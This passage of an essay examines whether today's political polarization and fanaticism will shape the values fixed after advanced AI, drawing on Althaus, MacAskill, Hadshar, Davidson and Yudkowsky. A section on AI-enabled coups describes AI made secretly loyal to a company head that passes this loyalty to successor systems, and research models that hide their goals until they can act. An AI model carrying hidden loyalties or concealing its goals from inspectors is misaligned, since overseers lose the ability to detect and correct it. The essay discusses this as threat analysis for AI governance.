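This reasoning is more convincing about existing regimes than about fanaticism in general. Fifty years would be long enough for a new movement to form and take over a major country, as the Nazis did. Religious fundamentalists also tend to have more children than secular people. One commentator suggested that prosperity may make politics more bitter, because people who have enough money compete for status instead. Althaus thought inequality and weak safety nets might be more to blame for the bitterness of American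 politics, but he agreed that competition for status could become more common as scarcity declines.

### A permanent minority

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics could permanently keep a small share of a world divided among several powers, even if they never dominate it. Several powers have shared the world throughout history, and even after the Cold War the United States could not remove the governments of Iran or North Korea. Several companies and at least two countries are now competing to build advanced AI. In January 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 per cent probability that transformative AI would lead to a multipolar outcome, up from 67 per cent the previous August.

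According to the essay, citizens probably could not overthrow totalitarian regimes. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the North Korean state has survived since 1948. AI surveillance would make revolt even harder.

Other powers might be unable or unwilling to intervene. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its weapons deter countries hundreds of times richer. Democracies may also see intervention as a kind of colonialism, or care little about people far away. The United States, for example, entered the Second World War only after Japan attacked it. If the victims were digital minds, outsiders might not agree that they could suffer.

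If one power takes everything, a fanatical group with a 1 per cent chance of winning will probably end up with nothing. In a multipolar world, the same group may be nearly certain to keep a 1 per cent share. Its expected share is the same in both cases, but in the multipolar world some people almost certainly live under its rule. Someone mainly concerned with the average quality of the future could accept that as a minor loss, but someone mainly concerned with preventing extreme suffering could not.

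### From polarization to fanaticism

The argument so far concerns fanatics, who are a small minority in most polarized countries. The essay connects them to ordinary polarization through its spiral of mutual fear, in which extremists also adopt absurd beliefs to prove their loyalty and both sides attack moderates. Its examples are Spain in the 1930s and Weimar Germany, where Communists and Nazis fought in the streets while their combined vote more than quadrupled in five years.

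Althaus attributes the Nazis' rise to the Treaty of Versailles, hyperinflation, the Great Depression, flaws in the constitution, and conservative politicians who thought they could control Hitler, as well as to the spiral of polarization between the two extremes. The two movements' combined vote also hides the fact that the Nazis made nearly all of the gains. By the election of March 1933, Hitler was already chancellor and his followers were terrorizing their opponents, so the result is a poor measure of what Germans wanted.

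The German case also raises doubts about one of the essay's remedies, proportional representation, in which parties win seats in line with their share of the vote. The essay favours this system because parties that need coalition partners have a reason not to demonize them. The Weimar Republic used it, and it did not prevent the outcome. It might still help in a country with two entrenched parties.

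War may be a more common route to fanatical rule than polarization. By the essay's own rough count, more than 70 per cent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during conflicts between great powers or as a direct result of them. Lenin, for example, came to power in a country that was losing the First World War. Surveys of Americans show that people can strongly dislike the other party without supporting violence, and the essay describes Western politics today as nowhere near as severe as its historical examples. Polarization can probably help fanatics when a state is already failing, but in a stable country it may go on for decades without producing many of them.

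Polarization could still lead to lock-in without fanatics. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, observes that leaving values open can look morally reckless. A liberal might fix liberal values to keep fascists from ever taking over, and a fascist has the same reason to shut out liberals and communists. In the second imaginary country, where each party expects to lose everything if it loses an election, even moderate leaders could decide not to risk the next one. The rules they fixed would reflect their fear of their opponents, even if their terminal values were ordinary.

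A society can become deeply divided while its values improve. The campaign against slavery divided the United States and ended in civil war. Some abolitionists, such as John Brown, were willing to kill for the cause, while others, such as William Lloyd Garrison, rejected violence but condemned slavery without compromise. Judged only by hostility between the camps, the calmer decades before the campaign grew would seem better, but more white Americans then accepted slavery or avoided the subject. A lock-in during those decades would have been far worse than one after the war. To judge what a polarized society would pass on, we need to know what divides its people and which side is likely to prevail.

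### The founders' values

Carry-over need not be bad. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the American founders wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and that those values survived in a recognizable form and gained influence for some 250 years. He says only that the United States might be first to build superintelligence, and that the order that followed might include AI-enforced institutions based on those values. In that case, the founders would have steered the distant future in a direction they would have liked.

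In this case, a set of rules and principles outlasted the partisan feelings of the time. Federalists and Jeffersonians loathed each other in the 1790s, but hardly anyone now holds a grudge on behalf of either. If today's politics leaves a similar legacy, future people may keep its constitutions and treaties long after forgetting its hatreds, although those hatreds could affect what the documents contain.

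The example is favourable largely because later Americans could change what the founders wrote. The original Constitution protected slavery, and an amendment abolished it only in 1865. MacAskill compares AI enforcement to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant, instead of relying on judges. If those ghosts had had the final say in 1865, they might have preserved much that the country had by then rejected. The amendment procedure may have been the founders' most valuable legacy, and an AI could enforce it as faithfully as any other clause.

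### Whether mainstream worldviews are safer

Some critics think the focus on fanatics overlooks the danger of mainstream ideas. One of them, a sociologist from Indonesia, argued that long-term risk often comes from ideas so widely accepted that people see them as simply rational. The sociologist drew on the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century German thinkers who asked how societies that considered themselves enlightened could organize mass killing efficiently. The critic's own example was the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom.

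Althaus agreed that the United States shares responsibility for those killings and other Cold War crimes. He blamed them on fanatical anti-communists, who saw the struggle as one between good and evil and excused almost any method. In his view, liberal governments had betrayed their principles, and those principles give people grounds to condemn what happened. He rejected the idea that Nazism grew out of Enlightenment reason, because the Nazis burned books, put the leader's will above evidence, and kept modern technology while discarding the values that had developed alongside it.

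Other readers noticed that communists defend their record in the same way, by saying that Stalin betrayed communism. Althaus answered that the Central Intelligence Agency had to hide its operations from Congress and the public because they violated the system's own rules, and that the government later released many of the documents. By contrast, he argued, a Leninist party that concentrates all power in itself is following its doctrine. He accepted a milder warning that liberals should not be complacent about their own capacity for error.

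His answer gives a good reason to prefer liberal institutions today, but it depends on their ability to correct mistakes. A free press and open archives revealed some of the truth about Indonesia, but decades too late for the victims. If a confident liberal government locked in its values before discovering its next serious mistake, it might be impossible to correct that mistake afterwards. The famines in British India suggest that such a permanent mistake could do great harm even without fanatics in charge. The essay argues that free-market ideology made the famines worse, but excludes them from its count of atrocities because nobody planned the deaths.

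Althaus and his co-authors belong to or sympathize with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they acknowledge that it could itself become fanatical. One critic asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, a question that any attempt to exclude fanatics from power has to answer. Althaus and his co-authors respond in part by proposing a founding charter for the period after advanced AI. Its most important rule would forbid anyone to deliberately inflict extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. This rule avoids some of the difficulty because it prohibits an act, regardless of the person's ideology. But its supporters would have to be confident enough in that one value to make it permanent.

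## The view that a few people's characters will decide

The argument that today's politics will carry over is strongest if the deciders resemble the society they come from, and some researchers doubt that they will. If one person or five people control advanced AI, the outcome may depend far less on how many of their fellow citizens hate the other party than on whether those few are cruel, vain or conscientious, and on what they had to do to win power. A sadist could seize control of the first imaginary country, where people marry across party lines, while a patient and decent person took charge of the second. An observer who later compared the two sets of values would guess wrongly which country had been bitterly divided. People who take this view expect C to be small.

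### Why rulers have needed other people

Public attitudes have limited even dictators, because no ruler can fight, collect taxes and grow food alone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives Ghana as an example in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. Officers there took power in a coup, but so many parts of society were dissatisfied with their rule that the officers handed the country back to a more democratic regime.

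The limit is looser than it appears, because a coup doesn't need the support of most soldiers. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when the plotters convince the armed forces that it already has. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side he expects to win, which is why plotters capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can overthrow a government that most of the other soldiers prefer, as long as those soldiers never learn how many others share their preference.

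A ruler who needs helpers also has to give them something to believe in. Davidson points out that anyone who wants to dismantle a democracy from within must offer a plausible ideology that supporters can rally behind at each step. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) describes the followers of fanatical movements as often ordinary people in search of meaning and certainty, whose conviction blinds them to their leaders' characters. Political culture has therefore affected tyranny by influencing which creeds could attract a following and how far the followers would go.

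AI that did the followers' work would weaken both influences. A ruler would not have to worry about his soldiers' consciences or preach to them. He could be indifferent to ideology and still rule, which is a problem for the view that today's politics will carry over. But a fanatic could also rule without persuading anybody. That would remove one of the main obstacles fanatics face, since they are a minority nearly everywhere.

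### How AI could replace human support

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors: AI loyal to the leaders of institutions, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. All three require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to obey leaders slavishly by default, because there will be pressure for systems that follow the law. But a president could argue that military robots should obey him because he is the lawful commander-in-chief. Engineers might then train the robots to obey both him and the law without deciding which comes first when the two conflict, and in a war the army might deploy them before anyone had settled the question. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because plotters expect human soldiers to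 refuse illegal orders.

Hidden loyalties could put an army under the control of someone outside the government. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI. He could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If the army later bought its robots from the company, the robots would obey him whenever he chose. Researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought considered AI deception in 2025 basic and easy to discover, but warns that outside inspectors may miss such deception if the company's AI is much better than theirs.

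Someone with exclusive access to powerful AI might not need loyal robots in the army. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could hack into robots that others control, or design and build weapons in secret. Access could narrow first to one or two companies, as costs rise and the leader progresses faster than its rivals, and then to those companies' executives, who could replace the researchers who now share access to the best systems.

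These factors reinforce each other. A president with uniquely good AI advisers, for example, could ask them how to get loyal robots into the army. Even the accomplices in a coup would no longer matter afterwards, because the new ruler could replace them with AI too. A party that put its leader in power would then have no way to hold him to its beliefs.

Politics would still matter before the coup. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to cause upheaval through lost jobs and polarizing new issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and they cite research that links upheaval to coups and the erosion of democracy. In the second imaginary country, the president's supporters might accept robots loyal to him because they feared the opposition more. The country's bitterness would have helped the president seize power, even if it had little influence on how he used that power.

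### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar and Davidson both worry about coups, but Hadshar puts more weight on gradual changes in wealth and in how well people understand what is happening. She described one such future to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates are people those companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and voters elect whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes. Public attitudes might come to resemble the oligarchs' own, but only because of that influence.

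The main cause in this account is that human work loses its value. Workers today can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and productive. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all of its revenue. Hadshar compares this with states that depend on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Another possible reason is that it depends less on oil, which would not be encouraging, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

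One could object that people have the vote for moral as well as economic reasons, and that they keep it when they retire. Hadshar agrees, but notes that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies. She also suspects that leaders who no longer need their citizens may eventually stop caring about them.

Her written profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, includes a scenario in which an invented company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development. Apex's AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over openly but don't need to.

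Gradual concentration of power doesn't require anyone to be a fanatic or risk prison, so the people who end up in charge could be quite unlike the leaders of a coup. Hadshar thinks that violent or illegal power grabs would tend to select people who lack empathy. She thinks it unlikely that an unusually competent person would reluctantly take control to stop a reckless race to build AI. Gradual concentration might select mainly for commercial skill and patience, which are weak evidence of whether someone is kind.

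### The argument from dark traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that a leader's personality can change history. They focus on people who score very high on dark traits such as narcissism and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, and mild versions are common.

Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and turned on former friends. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film of their deaths and had it shown repeatedly. No theory of race or class requires a leader to enjoy such things. Althaus and Baumann also note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists, like Stalin, but did much less harm. Juan Carlos I of Spain and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore rose within autocratic systems and then governed comparatively well.

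These comparisons suggest that character matters, but they can't isolate its effect. Khrushchev took over a country that had just lived through Stalin's terror, and his colleagues had good reason not to want another. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. They add that power can corrupt people who were not especially cruel before, and that people willing to murder and betray are more likely to win power in violent, unstable countries.

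If political culture produced these traits, that would support the view that politics carries over rather than the character view. Althaus and Baumann cite research that attributes about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality to genes and only about 5 to 25 per cent to the environment that siblings share. This suggests that even a tolerant country will contain some sadists. But these figures concern differences between individuals, and do not show how much a whole society's politics affects personality or how readily its institutions promote cruel people.

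Dark traits may be more common among leaders than among the public, because narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and may be better at getting it. These traits are also hard to detect, because most tests ask people to describe themselves and a clever manipulator can lie. Experienced politicians have done no better. Churchill misjudged Stalin even though he recognized that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler.

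Permanent power could make such differences in character more important. Autocrats repress people partly to protect themselves, and Hadshar points out in her 80,000 Hours profile that a ruler whose position was secure forever would have no rational reason to torture dissidents. A merely selfish ruler might therefore become milder once he felt safe, but a sadist or fanatic could carry on out of spite or ideology.

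### Why character and ideology are hard to separate

Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held their ideologies years before they ruled, and Mao had already embraced revolutionary violence by then. They built their doctrines from nationalism, racism or Marxism that was already in circulation. A man with Hitler's personality but no antisemitic tradition to draw on might have been just as cruel, but he would probably have chosen different victims and found fewer helpers.

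Althaus and his co-authors write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have very pronounced dark traits. They think narcissism may drive such people to invent ideologies or repackage old ones, and that the ideology then brings them devoted followers. But fanaticism and dark traits can also occur separately. Many fanatics would die for their cause, whereas people with strong dark traits usually care mostly about themselves.

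Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They chose to study personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government, so extra effort there may achieve less. That reason leaves open which of the two has more influence. They also cite surveys in which people with dark traits were more likely to support political violence or hold racist views. They suspect that the traits mostly lead to the ideology, since personality is harder to change than belief, but the correlations alone cannot establish this.

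AI would change the need for followers more than any other part of this history. An executive who took control in 2035 with a robot army could do without a mass movement, but he would still have formed his convictions in the politics of the preceding decades. C could then be lower than those who expect carry-over believe, but it would hardly be zero. How much lower depends partly on whether the people who lead technology companies and governments think like the public.

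### One decider or ten

The number of deciders also matters. Suppose that 8 per cent of a population is fanatical, which is within the 6 to 12 per cent that Althaus and his co-authors estimate for the world, and that deciders are picked at random. A single decider then has an 8 per cent chance of being a fanatic. A group of ten has about a 57 per cent chance of including at least one, since the chance that it includes none is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent.

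A fanatical majority is far less likely. There are 210 ways to choose six people out of ten, so the probability of exactly six fanatics is

210 × 0.08⁶ × 0.92⁴ = 0.000039,

or 0.0039 per cent. The chance of seven or more adds only about 0.0002 percentage points.

Now suppose that the struggle for power favours fanatics, so that each decider has a 24 per cent chance of being one.

| Illustration | 8% fanatical | 24% fanatical |
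|---|---|---|
| One decider is a fanatic | 8% | 24% |
| At least one of ten is | 57% | 94% |
| Six or more of ten are | 0.004% | 1.6% |
| All ten are | 1 in 93 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |

Under one-person rule, there is an 8 per cent chance that a fanatic gets complete control. If selection triples the share of fanatics among potential rulers, it triples this risk.

If all ten deciders must agree, fanatics can almost never impose their values, because they would need every seat. But more than half the time, at least one fanatic could block an agreement. If talks fail and the world stays as it is until people try again, the fanatic has only caused a delay. If each decider instead leaves with a tenth of the world's resources, there is a 57 per cent chance that a fanatic permanently rules at least one of those shares. A fanatic could also threaten a veto unless the others tolerate what he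 does in his own territory.

Majority rule gives the best protection against both a fanatical takeover and a lone fanatic's veto, but in relative terms it is far more sensitive to selection than one-person rule. When the share of fanatics triples, their chance of holding a majority rises about 390-fold, to 1.6 per cent, which is still only a fifth of the risk from one randomly chosen ruler. Calmer politics would help under either system. If it halved the share of fanatics from 8 to 4 per cent, the risk from a single ruler would halve, and the risk of a fanatical majority in a group of ten would fall by a factor of about 55.

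The example also shows a weakness in the character view. If the deciders are chosen at random, political culture still affects the odds that they are fanatics, however few deciders there are. The chance that a single random ruler is a fanatic equals the share of fanatics in the public, which is also the average share on a random committee of a thousand, though any particular ruler may be nothing like the public. C is small only if the struggle for power selects people for qualities that have little to do with the politics around them.

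Real deciders would also know and choose one another. Suppose that in one case out of ten, a leader drawn at random fills the other nine seats with people who share his outlook. If each person drawn has an 8 per cent chance of being a fanatic, the chance of a fanatical majority is then about 0.8 per cent, nearly 200 times higher than with ten independent draws. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend in the Forethought report that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through, or be approved by, several officials. Requiring several officials would protect people much less if one person had appointed them all.

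## The view that reflection will correct inherited politics

A decider who gained power as a bitter partisan might not remain one. He would have better advice than any earlier ruler, more wealth than he could use and, if nobody could threaten him, plenty of time to think. People who trust reflection expect that he would then shed most of the politics he absorbed in his youth before he fixed anything permanently. They can accept that deciders may well start out with their society's hatreds, which would make C large, but they think R will be small.

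### Why the hostility might not last

Much political hostility seems to come from error, scarcity and fear, and advanced AI could reduce all three. People hate their opponents for plans they don't have, compete with them for jobs, houses and public money, and worry about what they will do if they win. If a voter in the second imaginary country could check every rumour, had everything she needed and had no reason to fear a change of government, she would have few practical reasons to regard her neighbours as enemies.

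MacAskill and Moorhouse set out a broader version of this case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), though they end up doubting it. A lot of apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other people reason badly from principles they share, and would see the mistake once someone pointed it out. AI advisers could correct both kinds of error. They could also run billions of simulations for each person to show what she would think after millions of years of reflection from different starting points.

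Wealth might also make people more generous. Extra personal comforts quickly lose their value, but there is usually somebody else to help. A person with even a faint wish to do good might therefore spend most of an enormous fortune on it. Current giving by the rich offers little support for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish wants, such as the wish to own more galaxies, also have no limit.

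### Idealizing what people want

Preference idealization means having AI serve what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, instead of what they want now. It resembles ideal-adviser theories in ethics, which hold that a person's good is whatever a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for her. The adviser has to consider the actual person's situation. For example, someone who knew everything would have no use for a library, but she might advise her ordinary self to visit one.

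Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an early version of this view for AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would obey his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. Under his proposal, the first extremely powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Where the answers diverged, the AI would leave the options open.

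He measures the distance of such a prediction by how hard it would be to explain to the present person. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would not understand her own idealized wish.

### When the facts are enough

Anna, a hypothetical partisan, wants the other party's supporters jailed because she believes they stole the last election. They didn't, and she would be ashamed to jail innocent people. Like Fred with the boxes, she would drop her wish once she knew the truth, so an AI that jailed her opponents would not be helping her.

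Ben gives the same reason for the same wish, but if someone proved to him that the election was fair, he would find another charge, because he hates these people. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's medium-distance volition doesn't include the murder. If Ben also wants to hate less, idealization would remove his wish too.

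Clara wants her opponents punished whatever they have done, and she is proud of wanting this. More facts won't change her mind, and becoming more like the person she wishes she were might make her harsher.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 people who want their opponents punished, 70 are like Anna, 20 like Ben and 10 like Clara. Correcting factual errors would leave 30 who still wanted the punishment, so R would be 0.3. Full idealization would leave 10 and lower R to 0.1.

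It would be hard to tell the three apart by asking them, because all of them might say that the other party stole the election. Many real partisans also refuse to look at the evidence. Yudkowsky considers a Fred who won't discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty, and calls such a wish "muddled". A partisan has the same kind of wish if she ignores all proof that the election was fair but would be appalled to learn that she had jailed innocent people. Her wish depends on the facts even though she won't examine them, so she is closer to Anna than she appears.

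### A period for reflection

An AI could in principle idealize people's preferences by prediction alone, but in a long reflection, living people would do the thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to decide what it values, before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future would be. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

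Partisan disputes might well die out during a few centuries of reflection. But somebody has to decide who takes part, and the natural answer is to give everyone alive an equal say. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors accept that including many viewpoints generally improves the chance of finding principles that survive scrutiny. They doubt that this applies to fanatics, who would take part in order to shut the discussion down. One possibility they mention is to let everyone speak but limit which outcomes the process can produce.

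### Whether people would come to agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely that most people with power would reach the correct moral view and act on it, even in good conditions. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people with different ultimate aims will want different things.

Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church approved of polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

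People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 2.8 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres.

The moral progress of recent centuries is only weak evidence that more will follow. It may have depended on who won the major wars, or on an industrial economy that rewarded liberal values. Much of it also came about because mistreated groups protested, but chickens cannot protest, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

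Many people might not want open-ended reflection. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. A partisan could choose an AI adviser in the same way. Even someone who listened to an idealized version of himself might not understand the argument, just as a Sumerian priest could not have understood why online privacy matters.

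These doubts mostly concern a very demanding goal, a future at least half as good as the best one humanity could achieve. Inherited politics can disappear under much weaker conditions. Two people can end up far apart after long reflection without either of them keeping the party hatred they started with. If the values of the deciders in the two imaginary countries changed unpredictably, an observer could not tell from their final values which country had been bitterly divided. Today's politics might have affected those values, but not recognizably. Disagreement after reflection is therefore compatible with a low R. The partisan who picks an adviser forbidden to question him is a much greater problem, because reflection cannot move him from the views he started with.

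### What realists and anti-realists expect

Moral realists believe that some facts about value are true whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. MacAskill suggests that the two can usually translate each other's language, so that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. But realists and anti-realists have different reasons to worry about whether reflection will work.

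If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for Clara and her opponents to discover, and good enough reasoning might lead them to the same beliefs. Getting them to act on those beliefs is difficult, since correct morality may strike most people as strange. Some philosophers think that a sincere moral belief always motivates a person at least a little. If they are right, Clara may prefer not to learn that her enemies don't deserve to suffer. Others think people can hold a moral belief and be unmoved by it. If so, she could learn that her enemies don't deserve to suffer and punish them anyway.

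Under anti-realism, acting on the result is easier, because each person's idealized values grow out of what she already cares about. But nothing makes different people's idealized values converge. The procedure also involves choices that no fact can settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against simple theories, and how far a person may move from her present preferences. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only to maximize happiness, might disagree about which experiences were best. An anti-realist can still oppose Clara, but if Clara's idealized self approves of the punishment, the anti-realist may have to admit that Clara has made no mistake by her own standards.

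### Trade between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining, which could produce a good result even if only some people reached good values. This bargaining could include moral trades, which people make because they think the exchange improves the world. In one example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could take the Milky Way, while those who want the greatest total happiness take every other galaxy within reach.

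Trade works best when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both sides' values. Suppose two groups each hold half of all resources, and what each achieves is proportional to the resources it uses, so that each would achieve 50 per cent of what it wants on its own. Both should join a project that uses everything if it would give each of them 90 per cent, but not if it would give them only 40 per cent. A group that already holds 90 per cent of the resources would gain nothing from even the better project. A small minority therefore has to ask for something that requires few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, that people who care about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, if good treatment requires few resources.

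Similar values are sometimes the hardest to combine. Two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Rival parties may be in the same position when both care intensely about the same courts and schools. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a real example of something that cannot be shared out. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and some people on each side demand sovereignty over the place, which no amount of wealth could duplicate.

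Trade is even harder with someone who values suffering. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus notes that altruists could pay a selfish AI developer, who is indifferent to suffering, to use a slightly less efficient training method that caused less of it. A fanatic who wants the suffering would refuse.

Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover paid him. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good. Trade helps less when power is concentrated, because people with good values may not be among the few who bargain. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The essay's arguments, including those about trade, led him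 to raise this estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### The fanatic's idealized self

Althaus and his co-authors think many fanatics are like Clara. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they argue that a fanatic who became more like the person he wants to be might become more devout and unwavering, not more open to doubt. They imagine a theocratic leader who has tortured and executed thousands of people and gets control of superintelligent AI in 2040. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

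Another approach is to give AI written principles to follow instead of anyone's preferences. Althaus and his co-authors think this is safer if reasonable people choose the principles. But a fanatic with enough influence could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*, so there would still be a dispute over who chooses the principles.

People who are not fanatics can also be reluctant to revise their beliefs. In surveys the essay cites, 30 per cent of Americans said they would stick with their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them, and over 90 per cent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such a conflict. These answers are weak evidence about what people would think after long reflection, and putting religion above science does not imply hatred of anyone.

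The objection may also underestimate how much devotion depends on belief. Most devout people want to obey God because they think God exists and has spoken to them. Yudkowsky points out that if some scripture is the source of all goodness, idealization will reveal this, so a confident believer should expect idealization to confirm his faith. A believer who learned that his scripture was a forgery would lose his reason for devotion, unless he valued believing more than being right. Althaus and his co-authors infer from how fanatics behave that many of them do value believing more. But a fanatic who is sure his creed is true may refuse to listen in the same way as one who doesn't care whether it is true. Learning the facts could change the mind of the first kind but not the second. Nobody knows how many fanatics are of the second kind, though experiments on belief change could help estimate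 the number.

The order of the steps can change the result when a value preserves itself, such as a follower's wish to keep obeying his teacher. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to respect people's wishes about which of their desires it takes into account. If the AI asks the follower about this first, he will tell it to ignore any doubts he might develop, and his obedience survives. If the AI first works out what he would think if he knew more, it may find that he would see his teacher is a fraud and stop wanting to obey. Yudkowsky leans towards putting knowledge first. He reasons that something else must define "wiser" before anyone can ask what a person would count as wisdom if he were wiser. But a follower who would obey his teacher even after learning he was a fraud keeps his wish in either order.

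### Who sets the procedure

The objection also depends on whether an idealized self may overrule the present one. Yudkowsky says people may not overrule each other on this basis. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, because people are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. He would give an AI more freedom to overrule people's present views, partly because giving those views a veto can preserve prejudices. He writes that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

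Without a veto, people need protection against a procedure that goes wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need much stronger agreement to do something than to prevent it, though he is unsure whether to build this rule in from the start. He also suggests a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Fanatics may be about a tenth of humanity, and their preferences are often strong and clear, so this rule would help them block what others want. But it would not let them easily impose a hell, because the intended victims would object at least as strongly.

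He admits that his proposal could fail. If only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, the rest might agree that anyone with enough computing power could create innocent minds and torture them. He refuses to write in a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. At most he would allow a "Last Judge", who could look at the result and approve or stop it.

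To show why programmers should accept such limits, he imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same task. They can't tell him to study the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. He might accept advice to distrust his present opinions and consult an idealized version of all humanity, so they should do the same.

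This argument can't persuade a fanatic, because it works only on people who think they might be wrong. If a fanatic already controls the AI, nobody can make him choose a procedure that might change his mind, and R could stay close to 1. If a broad public chose the procedure, fanatics would be a minority and could lose their hatreds under rules that other people had written. Whether this served or overrode the fanatics' wishes would depend on how far the rules went beyond anything they now endorse.

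Ordinary partisans may present a different difficulty, because they may not trust an AI that corrects them. Anna would drop her wish if she believed that the election was fair, but in the second imaginary country she might assume that any AI that told her so was working for the other party. She would then keep her false belief even after hearing the correction, unless both sides had agreed beforehand on an adviser they could trust.

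## The view that no present human values will be kept

A partisan who won't listen to her AI adviser affects the distant future only if her values, or those of someone like her, end up guiding it. Some researchers doubt that any living person's values will. Competition could favour whatever values spread best, AI could pursue goals that nobody chose, or people could slowly lose control of institutions that no longer need them. In each case L would be small, and neither imaginary country would have chosen the values that lasted.

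### Selection among competitors

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warned of value lock-in. Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that lock-in could happen in two very different ways. A single lasting power could take over the world and suppress every departure from its values. Or many groups could keep competing until the values that best helped their holders survive and grow became the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

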